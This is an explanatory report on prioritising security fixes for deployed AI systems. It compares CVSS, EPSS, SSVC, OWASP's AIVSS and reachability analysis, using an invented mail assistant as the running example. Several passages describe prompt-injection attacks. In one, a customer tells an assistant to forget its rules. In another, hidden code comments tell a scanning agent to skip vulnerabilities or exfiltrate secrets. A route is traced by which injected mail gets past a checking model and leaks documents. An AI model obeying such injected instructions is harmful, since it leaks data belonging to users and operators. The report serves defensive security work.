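# Ranking the Risks of Deployed AI Systems by Attack Path, Fault Tree and Reachability

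## Deployed AI systems and the problem of what to fix first

Risk ranking in computer security means deciding which known flaws in a system to repair first, since nobody has time to repair them all. Security teams usually score each flaw by its own severity and start with the highest scores. The alternative is to start with flaws that lie on a route from something an attacker can access to an outcome the operator has to prevent. Both methods were developed for ordinary software, which mostly does the same thing each time it gets the same input. Systems built on AI models behave less consistently, which causes problems for both methods.

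### What a deployed AI system consists of

A deployed AI system is a model in use and everything its operator has added to it. A language model alone takes in text and produces text. To turn one into a product, a company adds standing instructions (what the assistant is for, what it should refuse), data sources for it to read, permissions that determine which files and accounts it can access, and ordinary software to carry text in and out. Many companies also add tools, which are functions outside the model, such as a calendar search or a command that sends mail. The model can call a tool by writing a request in an agreed format. The surrounding software then carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input.

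An agent is a system in which the model picks these calls itself, using each result to choose the next. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can act on a bad answer without a person's involvement. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), written for the security consultancy Mandiant, discusses agents that search a company's code for flaws and then propose repairs. These agents need write access to the code. Czarniak advises operators to give them short-lived credentials that work only for the repository and branch under review, so that an attacker who takes over an agent cannot reach the company's other code.

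An attacker may not need to break in to take over an agent. The model receives the operator's instructions and the material it should work on as one run of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, such as a customer who types into a shop's chat window that the assistant should forget its rules and approve a refund. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the text in an email, web page or document that the system later reads while working for somebody else.

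Indirect injection greatly increases the number of possible attackers, because anyone who can get text in front of the model can attempt an attack. Czarniak gives the example of an attacker who hides a comment in source code, or in a third-party package the code depends on, instructing a scanning agent to ignore vulnerabilities or send out the program's environment variables, where developers often store passwords and keys. A company that runs such an agent therefore has to treat its own code as untrusted input. It should treat plug-ins the same way, because a silent update can make a supplier's harmless plug-in malicious.

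### Vulnerability, failure, exposure and exploit

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to make a system do what its operator does not want. For example, CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products, let an attacker run operating-system commands without logging in, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The label comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public register that numbers disclosed flaws.

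A failure occurs when a system does not do its job, whether or not anyone meant to harm it. On 12 and 13 November 2026, Microsoft 365 went down for roughly 80% of its customers, with no attacker involved. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) relays Microsoft's explanation that a software update in July had introduced a bug that appeared only under heavier loads than the original tests had applied.

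A component is exposed when people or content the operator does not trust can reach it. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) describes the XWEB EVO, a box supermarkets use to control their refrigeration, which has a flaw that gives an attacker full control in a single request. A shop that leaves the box open to the internet exposes it to everyone, while putting it behind a private network connection greatly reduces the exposure but does not remove the flaw.

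An exploit is a working method, usually a piece of code, for using a vulnerability. Many vulnerabilities never get an exploit, and many of the exploits that do exist never reach a target. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* reports that researchers at the security company Claroty, with AI assistance, built exploits against the refrigeration systems that saboteurs had attacked in French supermarkets, in 28 minutes and for about $6 in usage costs.

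### More vulnerabilities than anyone can fix

KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE entries for the year by the afternoon of 13 November 2026. The tracking site CVE.ICU listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. In June, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams had predicted about 66,000 for the full year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The count passed that figure by September.

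Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examines disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026 and connects the change in them to AI. Greig (2026), in *Google*, an article for the news site The Record, gives the group's monthly totals of 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. The group also found that flaws AI tools had probably discovered were more serious than the rest, rating 39% of them low-risk, compared with 69% of the others. By Google's account, much of that difference probably arises because researchers point their AI tools at sensitive infrastructure.

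AI's share of the doubling is harder to establish. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of it to AI-driven search. But CVE records have no standard tag for flaws found by AI tools, and KIberblick notes that VulnCheck could credit only 442 of the year's entries to Anthropic, whose Glasswing programme uses the company's models to look for flaws in other people's software. Help Net Security points out that GitHub and VulnCheck have also been adding old flaws to the register. This accounts for an unknown amount of the growth.

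Attackers have so far exploited very few of these flaws. Google saw attacks on 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck puts the share at around 1.4%, and according to Clubic it added 1,363 flaws this year to its catalogue of those that attackers exploit. The estimates differ presumably because the two organisations see different attacks and count them differently.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google has counted 18 exploited vulnerabilities a month so far in 2026, up from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025. These later figures do not support what FIRST's forecasters concluded in June, that a team's load stays flat once it filters out the vulnerabilities attackers are unlikely to use. If the total number of vulnerabilities doubles and the share attackers use stays the same, the number left to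 fix after filtering also doubles.

Organisations were already falling behind before this. For its annual report on data breaches, the American telecommunications company Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled the vulnerabilities in a catalogue kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The catalogue lists only flaws that attackers are known to have used, so it is a shortlist of the most urgent repairs. CyberScoop reports that the organisations fully fixed 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, the data predates the surge in AI-assisted research, so the present share could well be lower.

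Operators also have less time to patch. VulnCheck's median interval between the publication of a flaw and its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Mandiant measures from the release of the patch instead and reports a mean of minus seven days, which Czarniak explains as attackers often striking a week before a patch exists. Prioritizing patches does not help with a flaw that has no patch, so the operator has to reduce exposure or limit what an attacker can do after exploiting it.

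Teams also cannot install every patch at once, because a patch can take down the system it was meant to protect. Help Net Security therefore advises testing each one on non-critical machines first. The same article reports that the number of CVEs had risen 114% above the total for all of 2025, while the number of patches in the software company Ivanti's catalogue had risen only 22%. One patch often repairs many flaws, so the work of installing patches has grown more slowly than the number of CVEs.

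Fixing only the vulnerabilities with the worst scores still leaves a long queue. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute, counted around 1,550 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity published by notable organisations in June 2026 and around 2,500 in July. Microsoft disclosed 1,093 vulnerabilities in November. Of these, 63 were rated "critical", and attackers were already exploiting one. Stephen Boyer, co-founder of the security company Bitsight, says in IT Brew's *How cybersecurity pros can handle a tide of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) that teams "will not and cannot get to everything".

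October 2026 gave a concentrated example of this problem. *Black October Made Attack Path Management a "Now" Problem* (Kohler, 2026) uses the month to argue for ranking risks by attack path. Kohler's employer, SpecterOps, sells software for that purpose, but security practitioners had also adopted the name "Black October" after several major incidents within a few days, according to Sundararajan's *Black October* in the Indian Express. On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind a large part of the web, announced two critical flaws that could give a remote attacker control of a server. Details leaked more than 12 hours before the patch was due. *Is the internet still safe?*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that by the next day GitLab had announced a patch for a flaw in its development software with a severity of ten out of ten, and Oracle had fixed a flaw in Java that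 it scored at 9.1.

Some operators, including government bodies in Europe, took their websites offline because they doubted they could patch in time, according to The Straits Times' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, dissents in the same article, saying that the bugs AI models find tend to be exotic and hard for criminals to use. The October events show that several top-rated repairs can fall due in one week, but they are no evidence that ranking by path would have ordered those repairs better.

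Google counted more than 1,500 vulnerabilities disclosed in AI-related software in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 782 of them were in agent orchestration frameworks, which connect models to tools and link their steps together. In frameworks such as Flowise and Langflow, attackers can use prompt injection to reach the components that execute code. Google has confirmed attacks on only a few of the flaws in AI-related software. Attackers used one of these flaws, in the gateway software LiteLLM, to take over the host machine and steal credentials.

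All of these flaws have CVE numbers because they are in products that many companies share. An overly broad permission in one company's own assistant ordinarily has no CVE number or published score, and neither does that assistant's tendency to follow instructions it finds in email. A team that looks after a deployed AI system has both kinds of problem on one list. Here, "finding" means any flaw, weak setting or observed failure that the team could choose to fix.

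### The mail assistant

To illustrate the choice, we use an invented mail assistant for the employees of a mid-sized company. It reads their incoming mail, opens web pages, searches the company's documents and can send requests to addresses outside the company. Its operator must prevent any confidential document from leaving the company. A security review has produced six findings, and every number in the table is made up for the calculation.

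| Finding | What the review found | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| L | A software library in the assistant's container has a known flaw, but the assistant's code never calls the library | Severity 9.8 out of 10 |
| I1 | The assistant obeys instructions hidden in a hostile mail | 0.05 per hostile mail |
| I2 | The assistant obeys instructions hidden in a hostile web page | 0.02 per hostile page |
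| S | The document search runs with permission to read the whole company's files | None: a setting |
| C | A second copy of the same model checks the assistant's actions and sometimes passes a bad one | 0.10 per bad action |
| O | Requests may go to any outside address | None: a setting |

The container in the entry for L is the sealed software package in which the assistant runs. The 9.8 is a score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for the severity of a single flaw. The other figures are probabilities. On average, the assistant would obey five of every hundred hostile mails and two of every hundred hostile pages, and the checking model would let through ten of every hundred bad actions. S and O have no probability because they are true of the system until somebody changes them.

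A team that ranks by severity starts with L, the only finding with a published score. That score is 9.8, close to the top of the scale. The other five findings have no score, so the team must either rate them by its own judgement or leave them unranked below L.

A team that ranks by path starts from the confidential document and asks how it could get out. An attacker sends a mail with hidden instructions, and the assistant obeys them (I1). It searches the company's files and retrieves a document that the mail's recipient may never have needed to open (S). The checking model approves the action (C), and the request sends the document to the attacker's address (O). The route from a hostile web page is the same but begins with I2. S, C and O lie on both routes, so they go to the top of this team's list. I1 and I2 follow, with I1 ahead as long as hostile mails are at least as common as hostile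 pages. L comes last because it lies on neither route, although it is first on the severity list.

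## What a severity score measures

Finding L heads the severity list because its CVSS score is 9.8. That score includes no information about the mail assistant. A team can check what went into it because the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which maintains CVSS, publishes the formula.

### How finding L gets its 9.8

The number is a base score, which FIRST defines as the severity of a flaw according to characteristics that stay the same over time and across users' environments. Under version 3.1, a scorer picks a value for each of eight metrics. Four describe how easily an attacker can use the flaw, and three describe the damage. The last, scope, records whether the damage spreads to components under a different security authority, as when a flaw in one program lets an attacker into another. L has the worst value for every metric except scope, which is "unchanged".

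| Metric | What the scorer decides | Value for L | Weight | Lowest possible weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must get | Network | 0.85 | 0.20 (physical contact) |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None | 0.85 | 0.27 |
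| User interaction | Whether another person has to do something | None | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | How much the attacker can read, alter or shut down | High for all three | 0.56 each | 0 |

The formula multiplies the first four weights, with a scaling constant of 8.22:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

It combines the three damage weights so that each additional kind of loss adds less than the one before:

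Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87

The total is 9.76, and FIRST always rounds up to the next tenth, which gives 9.8. Impact counts for more than exploitability here. If an attacker needed physical access to the machine to exploit the flaw and everything else stayed the same, L would still score 6.8.

The weights come from expert judgement. FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into low, medium, high and critical, then adjusted the formula with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche until the scores roughly matched. *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, a later study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found that the scores differed from the experts' recorded opinions by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The scores therefore summarise well what specialists consider severe, but by FIRST's account the working group fitted the formula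 to those opinions and not to records of which flaws attackers had used.

Version 4.0 replaces the formula with a lookup table built on expert comparisons. It also drops the scope metric. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains that scorers now rate damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately, and distinguish passive from active user interaction. A flaw with L's values scores 9.3 under the new version. The published score is still a worst case because, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, it combines the base values with defaults that assume the highest severity for anything an operator has not filled in.

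### The argument for fixing the highest score first

Teams that work down a list of base scores rely on an argument with three premises:

1. A team can judge a flaw without knowing the system around it.
2. The more severe a flaw is, the more risk it carries.
3. Competent scorers give the same flaw roughly the same score.

If all three hold, the flaw with the highest score is the one to fix first.

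FIRST's scoring rules give reason to doubt that a flaw can be judged alone. Scorers must assume that the attacker has found the flaw and that the component is in whatever configuration the attack needs, and they must ignore firewalls and other local protections. These rules are sensible for a supplier that publishes one score for thousands of customers. In L's case, however, the configuration the attack needs is a program that calls the vulnerable part of the library. The mail assistant does not call that part, so the 9.8 can be correct for the library but useless to this operator.

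Scoring flaws one at a time also leaves out how they combine. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) find that CVSS and several other security frameworks lack the causal structure to trace how an AI system's capabilities open particular routes of attack. They are concerned with catastrophic misuse, but the gap is the same for an office assistant, since no CVSS metric records that S makes I1 worse.

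Risk depends on both how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do, and the base score covers likelihood only through how easy the attack would be. In Microsoft's November figures, at least 62 of the 63 flaws that the company rated critical had no known attack at the time. These figures cover only one supplier in one month, and attackers may have exploited some of the flaws later. But attackers exploit so few new vulnerabilities that most flaws in any large, highly rated group have probably never been attacked.

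CVSS lets analysts adjust for this, but only slightly. One of version 3.1's optional "temporal" metrics covers the state of exploit code, and it multiplies the score by 0.91 when no exploit exists. This would lower L's score from 9.8 to 9.0, which is still critical.

Agreement between scorers varies widely. NIST, which runs the US national vulnerability database, compares its analysts' values with those submitted by the organisations that register flaws. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Artica PFMS as of 09/17/2025* (2025) covers 33 flaws registered by a maker of monitoring software. The two sides chose the same value for 140 of 264 metrics (53.0%), so on average they disagreed on almost four of the eight metrics per flaw. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025) shows 92.6% agreement with a company that specialises in AI security. Agreement with the CERT Coordination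 Center, a clearing house for vulnerability reports, was 83.8% in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for CERT/CC as of 02/09/2023* (2023), though some of the mismatches involve assessments that predate the comparison programme.

A single disagreement may matter little. HiddenLayer thought an attacker needed low privileges to use one of its flaws and NIST thought none, which moves the score from 8.0 to 8.8. Other disagreements change the rating. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Patchstack as of 01/23/2026* (2026) reports overall agreement of 77.5%. For CVE-2022-40218, however, Patchstack recorded no loss of confidentiality and a low loss of integrity, while NIST recorded high for both because the available description listed no limiting factors. Even if both had agreed that the flaw did not affect availability, their answers would give scores of 5.3 (medium) and 9.1 (critical).

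These samples are small, with 32 to 40 flaws each, and the comparisons cover the values scorers chose rather than the final scores. They also overstate real agreement, because many flaws share the most common values and two careless scorers would often match. They still show that a half-point gap between two findings may reflect who scored them.

### What FIRST says in reply

FIRST can fairly answer that it never recommended ranking by base score alone. It tells users to supplement the base score with temporal and environmental scores, and it treats the result as one input to a decision. It also says that CVSS does not cover money lost, the number of customers affected or threats to life.

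The environmental metrics are the more powerful of the two supplements. An operator can override any base metric to fit its own system and declare how much it cares about confidentiality, integrity and availability. If the mail assistant's operator declares that it cares little about all three, L falls from 9.8 to 8.0. If the operator instead records that the flaw can do no damage in this system, the impact becomes zero and so does the score.

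So CVSS can rank L correctly if the team already knows that nothing calls the library. Somebody has to establish that by examining the assistant's code, and the environmental score then mainly records the answer. Each operator also has to do this separately for each flaw, which helps explain why FIRST finds that suppliers typically publish only the base metrics.

### EPSS, the exploited list and SSVC

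Three other tools fill parts of the gap. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also hosts, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE within the next 30 days. The base score does not include this likelihood, so a team can use EPSS to rank a moderately severe flaw that attackers are likely to exploit above a very severe one that they will probably ignore. But the estimate covers attackers everywhere, so it would be the same for L whether or not the assistant called the library.

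CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities lists flaws that attackers have already exploited, rather than predicting which ones they will. A listing is therefore a strong reason to act urgently, but it comes too late for the first victims, and a flaw's absence from the list is weak evidence of safety. Verizon found that organisations fully fix few of the listed flaws, which suggests that a shorter list does not by itself solve the problem of limited capacity to fix them.

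Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the numeric score with a decision tree. A team answers a few questions and gets an instruction to defer, schedule, fix out of cycle or fix immediately. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) describes separate trees for suppliers, who write patches, and deployers, who install them. A deployer considers whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how the attack would affect people.

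SSVC comes closest to ranking by path, because it uses exposure and consequences, which are facts about the operator's own system. But it still evaluates one flaw at a time, and exposure is a property of the whole system. The mail assistant accepts mail from anyone, so a deployer could reasonably call it exposed and give L a high priority for that reason.

| Tool | What it adds to the base score | What the team must still find out about L |
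|---|---|---|
| Environmental metrics | The operator's own protections and priorities | Whether the assistant calls the library |
| EPSS | The probability of exploitation somewhere in the next 30 days | Whether an attack would work here |
| CISA's catalogue | Evidence that attackers have used the flaw | Whether an attack would work here |
| SSVC | A decision based on exploitation, exposure and consequences | Whether the exposed part of the system leads to the library |

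### Scoring attacks on language models

All of these tools were designed for conventional software. Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested whether four scoring systems could distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types: jailbreaks with and without access to the model's internals, prompt injection, evasion, model extraction, model inference, and poisoning. They scored each under CVSS, SSVC, DREAD (which averages ratings for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability) and the risk rating of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance.

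GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity scored the attacks, and the researchers averaged the scores and reviewed the reasoning. To measure how much the attacks differed, they calculated the coefficient of variation (the spread of the values relative to their mean) for the numerical scoring systems and entropy for those with fixed categories. They report that the scores varied little between attacks, and that more general factors distinguished the attacks better than the rigid categories of CVSS did.

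Under CVSS, all eight evasion attacks scored either 5.9 or 7.5, and all the extraction and inference attacks scored either 6.8 or 8.6. Nearly all of these attacks arrive over a network and need no privileges, so only the attack complexity metric separates them. Prompt injection scores varied more, from 5.9 to 9.3. SSVC separated the attacks even less. Of the 40 attacks in the prompt injection, evasion, extraction and two jailbreak groups, it put 34 in the "immediate" category, which doesn't tell a team which of them to address first.

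The researchers tested their method on nine older CVEs that already had official values. The AI scorers reproduced the full set of CVSS values for seven of them, though they may have seen the published answers in training. They reproduced the full set of SSVC values for only one, so the SSVC results need particular caution. Some of the CVSS totals are also wrong. For example, one jailbreak is scored 5.4, but its listed values give 3.7 under FIRST's formula.

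Averaging three scorers' results also tends to hide differences between attacks. But the scoring process added some differences too, because when GPT-4o gave two jailbreaks identical scores, the researchers asked it for distinct evaluations and it changed some of the scores. There is no independent measure of how dangerous the 56 attacks are, so similar scores could in principle be correct. The study is therefore stronger evidence that CVSS has few ways to distinguish these attacks than that it scores any particular one wrongly.

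### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP has tried to repair CVSS for agents with its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). AIVSS is based on the idea that an agent's freedom to act makes an ordinary flaw worse, so it starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score and adds part of the difference between that score and 10.

To determine how large a part, OWASP has assessors rate the agent on ten factors, each at 0, 0.5 or 1. The factors are its autonomy, its tools, how far natural language controls it, its use of context, its unpredictability, its opacity, its memory, its ability to change identity, its links with other agents and its ability to modify itself. The formula is:

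AIVSS = [base + (10 − base) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat] × mitigation

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither is true. The mitigation multiplier is 1 for weak protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

One of OWASP's examples is an assistant whose goals an attacker gradually shifts through conversation. The base score is 2.1, which is 7.9 below the maximum of 10. The factors add up to 6.5 and a demonstration exists, so the addition is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. With no effective protections, the final score is 7.1, which moves the finding from low to high. OWASP sensibly advises restricting the agent's autonomy and tools in such cases, because patching the underlying flaw will change little. For the mail assistant, that advice points to S and O.

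AIVSS has a serious weakness as a way of ordering repairs. OWASP's ten worked examples have base scores from 2.1 to 9.4, yet AIVSS rates seven of them critical and three high. OWASP tells assessors to treat findings within one band as equivalent, so the seven critical findings are tied. Only one pair changes places from the CVSS order, by a tenth of a point, and both are critical, although OWASP says the calculation can significantly reshuffle that order.

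This is because the formula adds to each score a fraction of its distance to 10. If several findings in one agent have the same factors, threat and mitigation, that fraction is the same for all of them, so a finding that started higher always finishes higher. The order can change only when assessors give different factor values to different findings, as OWASP does in its examples. L would start at 9.3 and could not fall below 6.2, even with every factor at zero and strong mitigation, because OWASP holds that no protection removes all of an agent's risk. That is reasonable for an agent's behaviour, but not for a library that the agent never uses.

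OWASP acknowledges that AIVSS is unfinished. It calls the 0.67 floor provisional until organisations report how well their protections work, and it is drafting a companion method based on SSVC. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates the current version to 19 March 2026, and the security vendor Spektion still listed 0.8 in mid-2026.

### Two findings that CVSS cannot score

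AIVSS also starts from a CVSS score, and the most important findings in the mail assistant do not have one. Under CVSS version 3.1, two scorers could give I1, the assistant's tendency to obey hostile mail, scores of 8.6 and 3.1. The first might reason that an attacker can keep sending mails until one works, that the assistant reads them without being asked, that the company's documents belong to a separate system, and that the attacker can reach all of them. The second might reason that an attack that fails 95 times in 100 depends on luck, that an employee has to ask for a summary first, that the assistant and its document search are one system, and that the attacker cannot choose which documents come out.

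Both readings are defensible, but neither makes proper use of the only thing the security review measured, an obedience rate of 0.05. The formula can represent that rate only as either low or high attack complexity, and the same would be true of a rate of 0.5.

The higher score is not really a score for I1 either, because the model's obedience has no severity until somebody specifies what the model is connected to. If the operator limited the document search to files the mail's recipient may open, the first scorer could lower the confidentiality loss from high to low. The score would then fall from 8.6 to 5.8, although the assistant would obey hostile mail as often as before. Microsoft could score EchoLeak, an injection flaw in its Copilot assistant, because it was scoring a particular product with known data and connections.

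S is even harder to score, because the document search is working as configured. FIRST tells scorers to count only what an attacker gains by exploiting the flaw, and an outsider cannot run the search. Taken alone, S therefore has no impact and scores 0. If the scorer assumes that the assistant is already obeying the attacker, S gets the same 8.6 as I1. EPSS and CISA's catalogue don't cover S, because they include only flaws with CVE numbers. The same setting can score 0 or 8.6, depending on whether the team has already traced the path from the mail to the documents.

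## Whether a flaw can be reached from outside

Finding L comes last on the path-based list because the assistant's code never calls the flawed library. Somebody has to check that before the team relies on it. Reachability analysis is the name for this check: it determines whether input from an exposed point can arrive at a given flaw or operation. Four kinds of link matter:

- network connections, which determine which machines can contact each other
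- code calls, in which one function runs another
- data flows, which carry a value from one place to another, such as from a mail into an outgoing request
- permissions, which determine what files, accounts and tools a component can use

The hostile-mail route to a confidential document uses all four links: the network delivers the mail, its text flows into the model's input, a code call runs the document search, and the search has permission to read every file. Removing any one of them would break the route.

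### Present, reachable, exposed and exploitable

L is present because the library is in the container, and the assistant is exposed because anyone can send it mail. But L is not reachable, because nothing passes that mail, or anything else, to the library. L is therefore not exploitable in this system, although attackers might exploit it in another company's product.

CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) gives suppliers standard reasons for declaring a product unaffected by a known flaw. The component may be missing, the vulnerable code may be missing from the component, the code may never run, an attacker may be unable to control it, or a built-in protection may block the attack. L fits the third reason, that the code never runs. CISA's examples include applications that used the OpenSSL library only to generate random numbers. They were not vulnerable to Heartbleed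 because that flaw was in a part of OpenSSL that the random number function never called.

EternalBlue is a flaw in Windows file sharing that can be attacked over a network. If a product keeps the file-sharing ports closed and its user cannot open them, CISA counts the vulnerable code as beyond the attacker's control. If the ports are open but a built-in firewall blocks them, CISA counts the firewall as a mitigation. The attack fails in both cases, but the flaw becomes reachable if somebody opens the ports in the first case or stops the firewall from blocking them in the second.

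A reachable flaw may still not be exploitable. *SCARVA* (2026), which presents a tool for analysing C and C++ software, gives the example of MongoDB, a database that includes vulnerable code from the compression library Brotli. The program contains a route to that code but never takes it under the default configuration. Reachability analysis would still report this flaw, and somebody would have to read the configuration to rule it out.

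### Building a call graph

A call graph is a map of which functions in a program can call which others. According to the Go project, the vulnerability checker for the Go programming language builds this map without running the program. The checker takes the names of vulnerable functions from a public database, then searches for a chain of calls from an entry point, such as the function that starts the program, to one of them. If a program imports a flawed library but uses only its safe functions, the checker finds no chain, and the programmer can postpone the fix.

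Searching a call graph for a route to vulnerable code is easy, but building an accurate graph is hard. No method can compute an exact one for every program, so all tools approximate. Most of the difficulty comes from calls whose target depends on a value. In the Go project's example, one function calls the method "Foo" on whatever object it receives. Two types, X and Y, have a method with that name, and only Y's leads to vulnerable code. A fast analysis links the function to both methods, so it reports a route through Y even though the program only supplies X. Go's checker avoids this mistake by tracking which types can reach each variable. But it ignores the actual values, so it can still report routes that never occur.

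Call graphs also miss real routes. The Go project warns that its checker cannot detect calls made by reflection, in which a program looks up a function while it is running. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, measured such omissions in two Python programs by recording which functions ran. A function that runs must be reachable, so their analysis was wrong about each of these functions that it had ruled out.

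The analysis, built on the code analyser Joern, had marked 123 functions as unreachable in asciinema, a program that records terminal sessions. Of these, 113 ran. In the other program, Sublist3r, 19 of the 24 functions marked unreachable ran. A few missing links in Joern's graph caused many of the errors in asciinema. The program's start-up code stores a class for each command, such as "record" or "play", and later runs the one the user picked. The graph had no link for that call, so any code reached only through it looked unreachable. Restoring four links made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

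The researchers chose programs for which Joern's graph differed from one made by hand, so these error rates are probably higher than usual. But earlier studies they cite also found large gaps. The Python tool PyCG captured only 49% of the calls observed in 39 running projects, while Java tools did better, with a median of 88% across 31 programs. Such gaps can have serious consequences because a team stops looking at a flaw once a tool labels it unreachable. In the two Python programs, the analysis ruled out five of six security warnings, even though the code behind all five ran.

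Agents rely on this kind of call. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the software reads a tool's name from the model's reply, finds the matching tool in a list and runs it with a generic command. The line that runs the tool doesn't name it, so an analyser can easily fail to trace the route past that point.

### Following data with taint analysis

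A call graph shows that one function can call another, but not whether an attacker's data can reach the called function. Liu and colleagues tested LLMSmith, a tool that reports chains of calls from user-facing functions to dangerous operations, on 20 open-source agents. The tool found 10 real vulnerabilities and raised 332 false alarms. Some false alarms arose because users could not control the data that reached the dangerous operation, and others because LLMSmith had matched functions by name and linked the wrong ones.

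Taint analysis follows the data instead. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Audit*, describe a version for agents written in Python:

1. Mark the sources, which are the places where untrusted data enters.
2. Trace where the program copies or passes that data.
3. Look for sanitisers, which are checks or conversions that should make the data safe.
4. Report a finding if the data can reach a sink, which is a dangerous operation such as running a system command.

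A language model interrupts the trace because source code analysis cannot determine which words of an email will affect which words of the reply. Agent Audit therefore treats the model's reply as a new source of untrusted data. This is a sensible precaution, and some designs go further and treat the model itself as hostile. But the tool can then report a route that exists only if the model writes something it may never write.

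A scanner reports a blocked route when it fails to detect a developer's own sanitiser, and hides a working route when it accepts a weak one. Agent Audit gives findings inside an agent's tools a starting confidence of 0.90 and multiplies this by 0.20 when it detects a sanitiser. This lowers the confidence to 0.18, and Agent Audit hides any finding below 0.30. Its list of sanitisers includes Python's type check, which can confirm that a value is text but not that the text is harmless.

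Taint analysis also finds only the sinks on its list. LLMSmith missed 25 vulnerabilities in the 20 agents, 16 of them because its list contained only three operations. The other nine involved indirect calls of the kind agents use to run tools. A standard list might not include sending a web request to an outside address, because many programs do this routinely. The mail assistant's operator would have to add it, because that is how a confidential document would leave the company.

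### How many vulnerable dependencies are reachable

Studies find that many reported vulnerabilities are in code the program never uses, but their estimates of the share vary widely. *CAPE* (2026) classed 43.3% of scanner findings as unreachable, including 53.0% of those for TypeScript and JavaScript and 27.4% of those for Python. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) examined 121 reported vulnerabilities in 12 popular Go projects. Checking whether the projects called the vulnerable code reduced the number by 74.4%, to 31.

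The Python results differ most. *Scalable and Precise Application-Centered Call Graph Construction for Python* (2023) examined 36 vulnerabilities in libraries used by nine projects. Its tool, JARVIS, could reach only six of them, and the older tool PyCG could reach four. The JARVIS result would make 83% unreachable, about three times the share in *CAPE*. The two studies examined different projects, and the 36 vulnerabilities came from only six libraries, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for Python in general.

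Whether a flaw can be reached also depends on the project. *SōjiTantei* (Chinthanet, Gaikovina Kula and colleagues, 2021) studied 780 JavaScript projects affected by 78 vulnerabilities. For 68 of the vulnerabilities, at least one project did not reach the flaw. The paper's tool was 83.3% accurate overall, but according to Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski it missed 47.6% of the cases that a manual check had found reachable. Overall accuracy can be high despite such misses when most cases are unreachable.

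A team can't run this analysis unless it knows which function contains the flaw. *A Reality Check* used Go because the Go database lists the affected functions in machine-readable form, which most vulnerability advisories don't. For a flaw like L, somebody may first have to read the library's patch to find the function.

These figures still support checking reachability before fixing flaws in order of severity. But *CAPE* goes too far when it describes its unreachable findings as flaws that no execution of the program can trigger, because Python tools miss too many calls to establish that. A team with limited time can reasonably fix the flaws marked unreachable later, as long as it keeps them open.

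### When the assistant can run its own code

Suppose the mail assistant's operator adds a tool that runs Python code written by the model, so that employees can ask for calculations or convert attachments. The tool runs in the same container as the flawed library. The assistant's source code still doesn't call the library, so a call graph would be unchanged. But the model can now write a program that imports the library, and no earlier analysis could have included that program. Whether anything can call the library now depends on what is in the container and what the tool allows.

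The analysis therefore needs different entry points. An analyst starts from the main function when studying an application, but commonly treats every public function in a library as an entry point, because any outside program might call it. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski used the library approach for a set of 20 known vulnerabilities, and in 13 of them the vulnerable code was an entry point. A container with a code-running tool resembles a library, so the analyst should assume that generated code can call anything in the container.

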